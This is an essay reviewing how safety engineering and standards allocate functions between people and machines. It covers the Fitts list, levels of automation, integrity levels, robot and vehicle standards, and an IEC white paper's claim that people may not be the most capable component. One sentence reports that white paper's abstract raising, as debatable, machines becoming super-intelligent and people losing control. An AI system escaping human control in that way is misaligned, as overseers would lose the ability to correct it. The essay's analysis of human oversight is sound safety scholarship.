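# Whether People Remain the Most Capable Part of a Human-Machine System, and What Safety Means When They Do Not

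## Human-machine systems and how their safety is judged

A human-machine system consists of people and machines that perform a task together. A pilot and an autopilot form one, as do the controllers, radars and computers of an air traffic centre. The system is judged by its joint result, such as whether the aircraft lands safely and on time, regardless of who or what flew it. Designers have usually relied on the person when the machine meets something it cannot handle. In a 2020 white paper, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes technical standards, asked standards writers to consider that people may not be the smartest component of such systems. That claim uses terms from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and from safety engineering.

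Consider a bench where a worker and a robot arm assemble a gearbox. The arm lifts a heavy housing out of a crate and holds it still. The worker lays in the gasket and starts the screws by hand, and the arm then drives them to a set torque. The work contains several functions:

- Sensing: the arm's camera locates the housing, and the worker's fingertips find out whether the gasket lies flat.
- Deciding: someone or something has to choose whether a slightly creased gasket is good enough.
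- Acting: lifting, placing, driving screws.
- Monitoring: checking that the torque on each screw rises as it should and that nobody's hand is in the arm's path.
- Recovering: getting back to normal work after a crossed thread or a dropped part.

Capability here means how well a person or machine performs a specified function under specified conditions. A robot arm will be better than a worker at applying the same torque repeatedly but may be worse at judging a gasket in bad light, so a single ranking of the two would hide these differences.

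### Dividing the work

Function allocation is the engineering term for choosing which functions go to people and which to machines. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues (1951) asked what men should do and what machines should do. Part of their answer was a list of eleven comparisons, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. People appeared to surpass the machines of 1951 at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines appeared to surpass people at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information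 briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which included computation), and doing many things at once.

The Fitts list is still a sensible guide to dividing the work at the gearbox bench, where the arm does the lifting and applies the torque, and the worker handles the gasket and anything unexpected. But Fitts and his colleagues limited the list to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. Several entries are now outdated. For example, they wrote that no one had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, but machine learning systems now reason inductively. In 1962, Fitts himself called the list trivial and somewhat misleading.

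The rule behind Fitts's list has lasted, and de Winter and Dodou defend it: designers should automate a function if a machine does it better, and otherwise leave it to people. But if designers can describe a human function exactly enough to compare it with a machine's, they can in principle build a machine to perform it, so the rule leaves people with whatever engineers have not yet worked out. Fitts accepted this in 1962. Other critics, including Sidney Dekker and David Woods, object to the idea of substitution itself, because giving a function to a machine changes the work that remains. If the robot arm takes over gasket inspection, the worker who no longer handles gaskets will get worse at spotting a bad one. De Winter and Dodou reply that a designer cannot use such theories to decide whether to automate the inspection. That seems fair, but the critics' point still holds, because a designer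 who has decided what to automate must then find out what sort of job is left.

Comparing how well people and machines perform each function is only one way to allocate functions. Inagaki (2004), in *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines*, lists two others: automate everything that can be automated and give people the remainder, or choose whatever split costs least to develop. Both can leave workers unsure which jobs are theirs, and accidents can happen when a worker wrongly assumes the machine is doing a job. Comparison can also mislead, because a person who is better at each of four functions separately may not be better when all four must be done at once, or in the eighth hour of a shift. Inagaki therefore argues for dynamic allocation, in which the designer also decides when each party performs a function. Control may then pass from one to the other during the work, as when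 a pilot hands the climb to the autopilot after take-off and keeps the steering.

In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested the list on a task similar to the one at the gearbox bench. They had 26 people remove simulated surface damage from a screen with a tool mounted on a robot arm. Either the person or the robot controlled the tool's position, and either one controlled its force, which gave four arrangements. According to the list, the person should control the position and the robot should control the force. Compared with the reverse split, this arrangement produced less damage to undamaged areas (p = 0.04, so the evidence is not overwhelming) and less frustration, with similar completion times.

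Mol and colleagues take this as support for Fitts, and it is when only the two mixed arrangements are compared. But neither mixed arrangement beat the person working alone on speed or accuracy, and the fastest arrangement had the robot do both jobs while the person watched for its errors. They had tuned the robot close to the limits of human performance and given it a path to follow, so its speed is weak evidence about less structured work. Still, once the robot could position the tool well, the claim that people are better at positioning was no longer a reason to give them that job.

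### Degrees of automation

A function can be partly automated. The best-known scale for the degree of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of underwater vehicles and manipulators that people operate remotely. The version below follows Inagaki, who added level 6.5 with colleagues.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
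| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out, with no veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks |
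| 9 | Acts, and reports if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Suppose the camera on the bench flags a creased gasket. At level 4, a screen advises the worker to discard it. At level 5, the arm discards it once the worker presses a button. At level 6, the arm discards it after five seconds unless the worker cancels. The step from 5 to 6 is more important than a one-level difference might seem, because level 6 is the first at which the arm can act without the worker's explicit consent. A lack of response counts as consent, even if the worker was looking away.

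Authority, the right to make a decision take effect, therefore passes from the human to the machine around that step. Inagaki points out that if the human must always have the final say, automation cannot go beyond level 5, and he doubts that many people would want this limit in a car about to hit an obstacle. A pilot warned of approaching ground has some 20 to 30 seconds to respond, while a driver has only a few. Level 6.5 is for emergencies as short as the driver's. The car brakes immediately while announcing it, so that the driver is less startled.

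A single number is too coarse to describe a system's automation, because a machine may do all of the sensing and none of the deciding. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, give separate levels to four stages of work, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The gearbox arm might score high on acquiring images, middling on analysing them, low on deciding about gaskets and high on driving screws. The model is meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far. Its premise, which resembles Dekker and Woods's objection to Fitts, is that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow researcher that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and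 that research should move out of artificial settings. The levels are therefore more reliable for describing a design than for predicting how people will perform in it.

In the upper half of the scale, the person's job becomes supervisory control. A computer runs the process through its own sensors and motors, while the person sets its goals, watches it, and intervenes when needed. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

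### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers instead start by asking what could hurt someone. Their basic terms come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish for standards writers. The 2014 edition defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

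The moving mass of the arm on the bench is a hazard whether or not anyone is near it. The risk depends on how often the worker reaches into its path, how often the arm moves when it should not, how badly it would injure the worker, and whether the worker could get out of the way. The last factor makes the risk estimate depend partly on human capability, because the worker has time to dodge a slow arm but may not have time to dodge a fast one. In this vocabulary, "safe" never means free of all risk, so Guide 51 discourages using the word as a product label and prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

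If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it in three steps, taken in the order set by ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety.

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or shrinks it: a lighter arm, rounded edges, a motor too weak to crush a hand.
2. Safeguards deal with the hazards that remain. A fence keeps the worker out, or a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening) stops the arm when a hand breaks a beam.
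3. Information for use covers what is left over, through warning signs, signals and the manual.

The order follows how much each measure depends on what people do. A weak motor protects a worker who is tired, untrained or asleep. A light curtain protects the same worker provided nobody has bypassed it. A warning protects only someone who has read it, remembers it and acts on it. After the designer has finished, the employer adds measures such as training and protective clothing, which also mostly depend on people. The order reflects a long-standing preference for protection that doesn't rely on anyone being clever at the critical moment, and it does not settle whether the worker or the arm is more capable.

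### Safety functions and integrity levels

Many safeguards are active, meaning they have to detect something and respond. Engineers call such a response a safety function. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Technical Requirements for Safety-Related Systems* (2011), from the United Nations' labour agency, describes the usual chain. A sensor detects a dangerous condition, such as a machine running too fast, and signals a programmable controller, which switches the machine into a safe state, for example by cutting power to the motor. A safe state is one in which the hazard is acceptably controlled. Stopping the machine often achieves this, but not if its arm is pinning someone's hand to the bench.

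Any link in this chain can fail. The safety integrity level (SIL) sets how unlikely failure must be. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the bands below from a 1990s draft of the standard now known as IEC 61508. The published standard kept them.

| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | one in 1,000 to 10,000 |
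| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | one in 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | one in 10 to 100 |

To read the table, suppose a fault in the arm's ordinary controller makes it overspeed once in ten years and, for simplicity, that every unchecked overspeed injures the worker. Suppose also that the tolerable rate of such injuries is one in 5,000 years. The injury rate equals the overspeed rate multiplied by the probability that the cut-out fails, so that probability must not exceed 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. Some SIL 2 cut-outs would still be inadequate, since one that fails nine times in a thousand would allow an injury about every 1,100 years. The table covers functions that a machine needs rarely. For a light curtain that stops the arm many times a day, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures instead, and SIL 2 means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour.

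Designers reach the higher levels partly through self-checking and duplication, which can also cause needless shutdowns. In the draft standard's figures for SIL 2, a protection system with two well-monitored channels, either of which can stop the machine, needs a full test only every 36 months but shuts the machine down needlessly about every ten months. With three channels and a two-out-of-three vote, needless shutdowns happen about once in 168 years. Someone has to investigate and restart the machine after each one, so a design that stops the machine more readily creates more recovery work for people.

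Duplication also gives little protection against a mistake in the specification, because both channels will contain it. If nobody foresaw that a worker might lean in from behind the arm, a cut-out could meet SIL 3 and still never operate in that situation. An integrity level measures how dependably a function does what its designers specified, not whether they specified the right thing. The specification is harder to judge for a machine that must interpret a cluttered scene than for one that must detect a motor turning too fast.

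### What a person can be in the system

"The human" in arguments about automation may refer to someone in any of five roles, and each asks for different abilities.

An operator, such as a worker seating a gasket, performs functions directly. A supervisor oversees a machine that performs them and may override it, which means replacing its decision or action with their own. A technician watching six robot arms from a desk is a supervisor.

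The fallback is whoever or whatever must bring the system to safety when normal operation fails. A cut-out and a brake may be enough for the gearbox arm, with people needed only to restart production. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so a pilot has to take over if the automation cannot continue. De Winter and Dodou note that in 1951 Fitts and his colleagues urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, since good decisions in an emergency require an understanding of the minutes before it. The foreword to Fitts's report raised the possibility of making machines the monitors and left the question to research. Analysts can estimate a human fallback's probability of failure on demand, as they can for a cut-out, but a manufacturer cannot build a person to meet SIL 2.

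A bystander, such as a colleague walking past the bench, is someone the system must protect but who plays no part in operating it. Bystanders need no skill, and a design that relies on them to jump clear gives them a safety task they don't know about. The worker is in a similar position whenever the arm moves behind them.

Finally, someone is responsible, meaning that they have to answer for the result. This may be the worker, the employer, the firm that installed the arm or its manufacturer, and some of them may never enter the building. Whoever is responsible need not be the most capable part of the system. A supervisor can be answerable for an arm that moves too fast for anyone to correct, and improving the arm's performance does not by itself change who has to answer when it hurts someone.

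## The claim that people may not be the most capable component

The claim comes from the IEC's white paper *Safety in the future* (2020), which is about how robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and networked devices change the way people and electrical equipment work together. The paper is not binding, since the IEC uses white papers to suggest what future standards should cover. Kazuhiko Tsutsumi of Mitsubishi Electric directed the project as convenor of the IEC's Market Strategy Board, and Coen van Gulijk of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, made major contributions.

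### Where the recommendation came from

Much of the push came from Japan. Toshihiro Fujita (2022) writes in the Japanese article *A New Global Trend Toward Improving Workers' Well-being through Safety and Security* that the country's economy ministry backed the project. Fujita co-wrote the white paper and was an executive at IDEC, which makes safety equipment. Since 2015, he and others in Japan had promoted "collaborative safety", in which people, machines and their surroundings share information to prevent accidents.

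Fujita explains the idea by analogy with a lion. Until about the 1980s the lion was loose, and people stayed safe by being careful around it. By about 2000 designers had accepted that people make mistakes, so they put the lion in a cage. Collaborative safety lets it out again with new safeguards, because a cage protects workers but does not necessarily make them more productive.

The backers therefore had both commercial and safety reasons. The same ministry's slides, *Standardization of "Collaborative Safety" to contribute to Well-being* (METI, 2024), present well-being as a "new value" that could speed up market expansion, and they call for more technical standards. Companies that sell sensors and robots would gain from standards that accept their products in place of fences. The claim may still be true, but its appearance in an IEC document is weak evidence for it.

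A longer abstract, on the AI Standards Hub's *Safety in the future* page, gives the safety motives. It cites an estimate that 2.78 million workers die each year from accidents and work-related diseases, and says that people still play a major role in causing workplace accidents, whether in design and planning or on the job. It also raises the possibility that machines will become super-intelligent and people will lose control, but describes the probability as open to debate.

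None of this shows that machines are more capable. Disease accounts for most of those deaths, so the total is a poor measure of how well people work with machines. Accident statistics include the mistakes people made but not the accidents they prevented. If people make mistakes in design and planning, they will also make mistakes when designing the smarter machine.

The abstract lists four principal recommendations:

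1. Set social goals that combine safety with efficiency, and achieve safety through cooperation between people and machines instead of separation.
2. Consider that humans "may not be the smartest component" in a new collaborative system, and work out a new concept of safety by developing technology and reconfiguring "man's place in the system".
3. Add "leading" indicators to accident statistics. These are measures that can give warning before anyone is hurt, such as how often workers bypass a guard.
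4. Draw on safety psychology, sociology and the study of human behaviour when writing standards, as well as on engineering.

The move from separation to cooperation makes the question about the smartest component pressing. If a fence surrounds the robot arm at the gearbox bench, the worker is safe whether or not the arm can recognise a hand. Without the fence, a person or a machine has to notice the hand in time, and the designer must decide which to rely on. The question has also moved beyond a discussion document. According to IDEC, the IEC developed its Guide 127 on collaborative safety, published in 2026, from the white paper.

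### The argument and its premises

The abstract states the recommendation about people without arguing for it. A reasonable reconstruction of the argument is:

1. Machines perform some safety-relevant functions better than people do.
2. Current safety concepts give people the last word over the machine, or the last duty when it fails.
3. People with that authority or duty sometimes produce a worse result than a different arrangement would have produced.
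4. Those safety concepts can therefore add risk.

Nothing here requires super-intelligence. A machine that is better at one function, such as braking for a pedestrian, is enough to raise the problem.

Whether machines outperform people is an empirical question that researchers have to answer separately for each function and set of conditions. Whether a person or a machine has final authority is a design choice made by engineers, standards writers and legislators, who can change it. Anyone can find out what they chose by reading the documents, but judging whether they chose well requires other evidence.

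The claim that people make the result worse is also empirical, and it most needs evidence because it does not follow from the machine being better. A supervisor who is less accurate than the machine can still prevent accidents if they mostly step in when it is wrong. Greater accuracy will not prevent accidents if the supervisor always steps in too late.

"The last word" and "the last duty" also lead to different kinds of accident. Suppose a car brakes for a cyclist the driver has not noticed, and the driver overrides the braking by pressing the accelerator. The driver had the last word and used it badly. Now suppose the car's automation meets roadworks it cannot handle and hands control to a driver who has been reading, in what is called a takeover. This driver had the last duty and could not carry it out. A designer could address the first case by limiting what the driver may override, but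 that would not help the second driver, who needs either more warning or a car that can stop safely by itself.

Not all safety concepts give people final authority, either. A light curtain stops the robot arm whether or not the worker agrees, and designers put Fujita's lion in its cage because they did not trust people to be careful. Designers gave the light curtain this authority because stopping the arm is usually safe, so a mistaken stop does little harm. A designer can therefore give a machine final authority without believing that it is the most capable component, and can withhold that authority from a very capable machine whose mistakes would do serious harm.

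The white paper concludes that existing concepts can add risk, and it also calls for a new concept. That call depends on a further premise, that some available design would be safer overall, which is harder to establish. For example, taking away a driver's power to override the brakes prevents bad overrides, but also good ones, such as accelerating out of the path of a lorry.

### Four meanings of "smartest"

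The premise that machines do some things better is plausible partly because "smartest" can mean several things. At least four matter for safety:

- Accuracy is how often a person or machine gets the right answer in cases like those in the test.
- Speed is how quickly the answer comes and takes effect.
- Handling unforeseen cases means doing something sensible in a situation that the designers did not anticipate and the training did not cover.
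- Having the right aims means pursuing what the people affected would want, with the right balance between goals that conflict.

In an invented example, an automatic braking system is more accurate and faster than attentive drivers. In tests on ordinary streets, it detects 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians, while the drivers notice 990. It starts braking in a fifth of a second, while the drivers need more than a second.

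If a man crosses the road carrying a sheet of plywood that hides everything except his shoes, a human driver infers that someone is carrying it and brakes. An automated driving system may find nothing that matches a pedestrian and keep going. TNO's web page *Is it safe for self-driving cars to hit the road yet?* (2024) explains that an AI system learns to recognise pedestrians from pixels, without knowing what a pedestrian is in the way that people do. KAN (2021), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, notes more generally that training data cover only some of the possible inputs. Nobody can therefore reliably rule out that some input will cause a wrong decision.

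The system can also have the wrong aim. Suppose its designers penalised needless stops heavily because passengers dislike sudden braking. While the system is unsure whether a shape at the kerb is a child or a bin, it keeps its speed. A careful driver would slow down, because hitting a child is far worse than braking for a bin. Better detection would make such moments rarer, but it would not correct how the designers weighed needless stops against collisions. Faster brakes wouldn't help either, since the system would still delay using them.

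People do not always handle unforeseen cases better than machines, or have better aims. TNO's description fits a detector trained only on labelled images. Models also trained on text can describe what a pedestrian is and may connect the plywood with the shoes, though whether they do so reliably in a moving car needs testing. Drivers have limited experience too, and some freeze when they meet something new. A driver who is late for work may also care more about making the next traffic light than about watching the kerb.

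The evidence is still unbalanced, because tests can measure accuracy and speed directly but by definition leave out the cases their designers did not foresee. Even a fair set of tests will therefore mostly measure the two abilities on which machines are most likely to win. The 999 detections in the example are good evidence of how the machine performs on ordinary streets, but very little evidence of how it handles plywood.

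People who disagree about the future of safety often have different abilities in mind. ICSI's *Bringing together humanity and technology in context*, a study of safety in high-hazard industries in the 2030s, describes two outlooks, one focused on human empathy, judgment and making sense of events, and the other on computing power and speed. It concludes that neither is adequate for real workplaces, where people and technology depend on each other in complex ways. That is right about workplaces, but a car's designer still has to decide who can apply the brakes. For emergency braking on ordinary streets, where time is short and the task is well defined, accuracy and speed should count for most. They should count for less when someone has to decide whether to keep a damaged chemical plant running.

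### Three older objections

Human-factors researchers were debating comparisons between people and machines long before 2020. Nehemiah Jordan's *Allocation of functions between man and machines in automated systems* (1963) rejected such comparisons because, as Fitts came to accept, engineers can build a machine for any human function that they can describe well enough to compare. Jordan thought that people were flexible but inconsistent, and machines consistent but inflexible. He called them complementary and wanted designers to think about tasks that people and machines do together instead of dividing the functions between them. On this view, it makes little sense to look for the smartest component, because the system depends on what both contribute.

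A defender of the white paper can give up the word "smartest" and keep the argument, which needs only comparisons on particular functions. We can sensibly ask, for example, whether a driver or a braking system stops sooner for a pedestrian. Jordan's contrast is also weaker now, because machine learning systems can handle much variation that nobody programmed into them. His objection is stronger where no one can specify the function in advance. People have the job of dealing with whatever goes wrong, but no one can fairly test them against machines at it, so a machine's better performance on other functions doesn't show that it should take over that job.

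The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, accepted that machines outperform people at some functions and examined how automation affects the people who operate them. In the industrial processes she wrote about, a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when conditions become abnormal. But someone who rarely runs the plant loses the skill to run it. They may also know little about its current state when they have to take over, which is likely to be a difficult time because conditions have just exceeded what the automation can handle.

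Bainbridge's argument about the final say is even more useful to the white paper's defenders. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the designer may have installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for these decisions, in which case the check relies on the same inadequate judgment. Bainbridge thought this gave the human monitor an impossible task.

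She argued that the more advanced a control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator". Designers are people too, and their errors can cause problems for operators. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for these ironies in three fields that depend on technology and found that they remained, even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

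A defender of the claim can reply that people may be unable to do a job even if it is crucial. If the hardest cases go to an operator who is out of practice, that is a reason to change the operator's job, perhaps by having the plant shut itself down. This is a good answer where shutting down is safe and simple, but a weaker one where the process has to continue. Even an automatic shutdown depends on designers foreseeing the conditions that should trigger it. Bainbridge's paper therefore gives good reasons to think that the usual human role can add risk, but much less reason to think that removing the person would reduce risk.

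Dekker and Woods, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), objected to using comparisons of people and machines to decide which should do each task. "MABA-MABA" is short for "men are better at, machines are better at", the form of Fitts's list. They argued that automation changes the work left to people and so creates new human strengths and weaknesses that are hard to predict. A driver with automatic brakes, for example, has to learn when they work, interpret their warnings and resist the temptation to look away. Measuring how quickly drivers brake without automation doesn't show how well they will do these new tasks. Dekker and Woods thought designers should spend less effort on dividing up control and more on how people and machines can work together.

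This is the most damaging of the three objections to the phrase "smartest component", because it applies even if the machine is better at the function. Even if automatic brakes react sooner than drivers do, cars with them may not have fewer accidents. A defender can point out that the white paper also proposed to reconfigure the human's place, so it was not recommending simple substitution. The objection also applies to the opposing rule that people must always have the last word because they have better judgment. That rule also allocates functions by comparing people with machines, and it creates new work, since someone has to stay alert for the rare moment when that judgment is needed. Both sides therefore need evidence about whole arrangements, such as how often the car hits someone when the driver can override the brakes and how often it does when the driver cannot.

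## What safety standards and laws assume about people

The case for a new concept of safety assumes that existing concepts give people final authority over a machine, or final responsibility when it fails. Standards and laws are a good place to check this assumption because they record what committees and legislators chose. Depending on the field, a text may treat people as a source of error, as bodies to protect, as the fallback, or as the benchmark a machine has to match. Unlike laws, standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union (EU), however, manufacturers have a strong reason to follow certain listed standards, because authorities presume that a product meeting them also meets the law.

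### People as a source of error

ISO 12100, the machinery standard that sets the three-step order of risk reduction, requires designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The 2010 edition, which ISO has been revising, defines this as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Examples in its clause on identifying hazards include reflexes when something goes wrong, lapses of concentration, taking the easiest way to do a job, and pressure to keep the machine running.

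Suppose a screw rolls under the robot arm at the gearbox bench. The worker can stop the arm, fetch the screw and restart, or can save a minute by reaching in while it is moving. The designer has to assume that some workers will reach in, and cannot simply forbid it in the manual if a design change or a guard would deal with the hazard. The designer must also consider how tempted workers will be to bypass the guard, which depends on how much it slows their work.

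A worker who reaches under the arm is not necessarily stupid, and may have judged the production target quite accurately. The standard makes the designer responsible for safety, so it requires nothing of a worker who is less capable than the arm. It accounts for a worker's chance of avoiding harm, but does not list the accidents that workers prevent by noticing that something looks wrong. A designer who follows it closely will therefore learn a lot about what people might do to the machine, but perhaps little about what the system would lose without them.

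The IEC has gone some way towards correcting this in *Guidance on human aspects of dependability* (IEC 62508, 2025), which replaced a 2010 edition. According to its foreword, the new edition puts less emphasis on human error and methods of calculating error rates, and more on how organisations can support people in their tasks. Clause 5.2.2 covers human strengths as well as limitations, and clause 5.4.2 covers allocating tasks between humans and machines "to optimize dependability". A current international standard therefore addresses Fitts's question, but it offers only guidance and sets no limit on what a designer may automate.

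### People as bodies to protect

Robot standards have to protect people regardless of what those people are thinking. Part 2 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, includes the methods of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a space with people. One method monitors the distance between worker and robot and slows or stops the robot before they can touch. Another allows contact but limits its force.

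The first method needs a minimum distance. Suppose the gearbox arm moves at 1 metre per second, and its control system takes 0.1 seconds to react to an approaching worker and another 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. If the sensors do not measure the worker's speed, the method assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, straight towards the arm. The distance is then the sum of three movements:

- The worker covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the arm is still.
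- The arm covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- The arm covers about 0.15 metres while braking, if it slows evenly.

The arm must start reacting while the worker is still at least 0.89 metres away, plus a margin for an outstretched hand and sensor error. The calculation accounts for the worker's walking speed but not for their ability to see the arm coming and step aside.

Force limits similarly depend on the worker's body, not on skill. ISO/TS 15066 allowed a robot arm to press on a hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and up to twice that in a brief knock. Its pressure limits came from tests of when volunteers began to feel pain.

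Of the four assumptions, this one depends least on who is more capable, because an arm that plans better than any human can still crush someone's fingers. But it covers only part of safety. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a review by researchers at two Dutch universities, criticizes the robot standards for concentrating on collisions and seldom dealing with fear, fatigue or the strain of working beside a machine. It also notes that standards writers had deleted "physical" before "injury" in the definition of harm, partly to include unreasonable psychological stress. The force limits did not change with the definition. They also don't cover the arm's decisions, so an arm could meet every limit and still fit the wrong gasket to a gearbox that later fails. The IEC's Guide 127 on collaborative safety treats people as sources of safety information as well as bodies.

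### People as the fallback

Car standards rely on people much more. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, the manufacturer rates how severe the injuries from an electronic failure could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm, which the standard calls controllability. Part 3 of the 2018 edition defines the controllability classes by percentages, and the table below shows what they mean for a fault that could kill people in a common driving situation. The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) runs from A to D, with D the strictest.

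| Controllability | Share of drivers or others who can usually avoid harm | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No ASIL; ordinary quality management |
| C1 | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | ASIL C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | ASIL D |

ISO 26262 thus allows human skill to substitute for some engineering. If 95 drivers in 100 can hold the car straight when a steering motor pulls to one side, the manufacturer may build the motor's electronics to a lower level than if only 80 can. The evidence for such a percentage may be weak. ISO's guidance accepts a trial in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope as support for class C2, but this result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 85% of drivers would cope. Faults also become harder for drivers to control as automation increases. A driver who is steering feels the pull at once, while one who is reading may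 not react in time, so the same fault can move from C2 to C3. The standard then correctly requires better electronics, provided the manufacturer's rating reflects how drivers will actually behave.

SAE International, an engineers' association, describes a different kind of fallback in J3016, its scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. In the 2021 edition, a Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat becomes the "fallback-ready user". This person need not watch the road, but must be qualified to drive, able to take over, and receptive to a request to do so, much as someone can hear a smoke alarm without watching it. They must also respond to an obvious vehicle failure, such as a broken suspension. J3016 is a set of definitions, so it does not establish that people can do this job.

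The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns the idea into requirements. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car by themselves at up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between the two directions. When the system cannot continue, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. It must keep driving in the meantime and strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system normally waits at least ten seconds after the first request before starting a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a standstill. At top speed, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Experiments can test whether drivers can understand the situation in that time.

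The car also has to check that a driver is available by detecting at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot detect them, it warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand after at most 15 seconds of warnings. A driver can blink while watching a film, so these signs show that someone is awake in the seat but not that the person knows about the lorry in the next lane. The regulation does not rely entirely on the driver, however, because the car has to stop itself if nobody responds. In this respect it already departs from the view of safety that the IEC's white paper criticised.

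UN Regulation No. 171, a related regulation, relies more heavily on the driver. In the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it covers systems that help to steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. Such a system might be unable to comply with every country's traffic rules, and the driver's "continued involvement" is supposed to make up for this. The regulation also acknowledges that the better the system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it, sometimes to the point of mistaking it for full automation. This is one of Bainbridge's ironies, since the driver has to make up for the system's remaining faults but becomes less likely to do so as those faults become rarer.

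### Fields that limited reliance on people long ago

Chemical plants also use people as a fallback, but safety engineers there have long given them only limited credit. In layer-of-protection analysis, an engineer multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists typical probabilities of one in ten that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm, and one in a hundred that a trained person who is not under stress makes an error. It also gives one in a hundred for the failure of an automatic control loop. The operator's higher failure probability therefore reflects the time pressure and uncertainty of an alarm more than a general human unreliability.

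To see the effect of the one-in-ten figure, suppose a fault in a solvent tank's level control starts to overfill the tank once every ten years. The company will tolerate one spill in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year.

| Safeguards | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 a year | One spill in 10 years |
| Operator alarm | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | One in 100 years |
| Automatic shutdown only | 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 | One in 2,000 years |
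| Alarm and shutdown | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 | One in 20,000 years |

The shutdown in this example fails five times in a thousand demands, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. It reduces the risk by a factor of 200, and the operator reduces it by another factor of ten. The operator is still needed because the shutdown alone misses the target. To do without the operator, the company would need a shutdown that fails no more than once in a thousand demands, at the border of SIL 3.

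The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm relies on the same level sensor whose fault started the overfilling, it will not sound, and the operator will have nothing to respond to. The correct figure for the alarm is then 1, however good the operator is. IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industries, limits the risk reduction engineers may claim for safeguards that run through a plant's ordinary control system, including many alarms. The 2016 edition, amended in 2017, caps the claim at a factor of ten, and the first edition of 2003 had a similar limit.

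Using the same figure of one in ten for every operator is crude. Wen points out that such analyses usually treat human intervention as a simple factor without examining what makes it fail, whereas a method from the nuclear industry considers 20 influences, including noise, training, fatigue and time pressure. Wen concludes that plants should improve human reliability as well as their machines. That may be worthwhile, but if engineers keep using one in ten for everybody, their calculations will not reflect how well a plant trains its operators.

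Nuclear regulators went further. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association's reference levels for existing reactors, last revised in 2020, require safety functions to work automatically or by passive means, such as gravity, so that operators need not act for 30 minutes after an accident begins. Designers must justify any reliance on earlier operator action. German nuclear rules have had a 30-minute criterion for decades. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, which dates from 1984, instead sets minimum times that vary with the kind of event.

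The rule requires the safety analysis to succeed even if operators do nothing useful for the first half hour. They may act during that time, but they can find out what has happened before anyone depends on them. The reactor's protection system does not need to be more capable than they are overall. It only has to detect certain conditions and start the right pumps, faster and more dependably than a surprised person could. The weakness of the rule is that operators can still do harm during the half hour, for example by switching off a working pump, so the designer needs separate protection against that.

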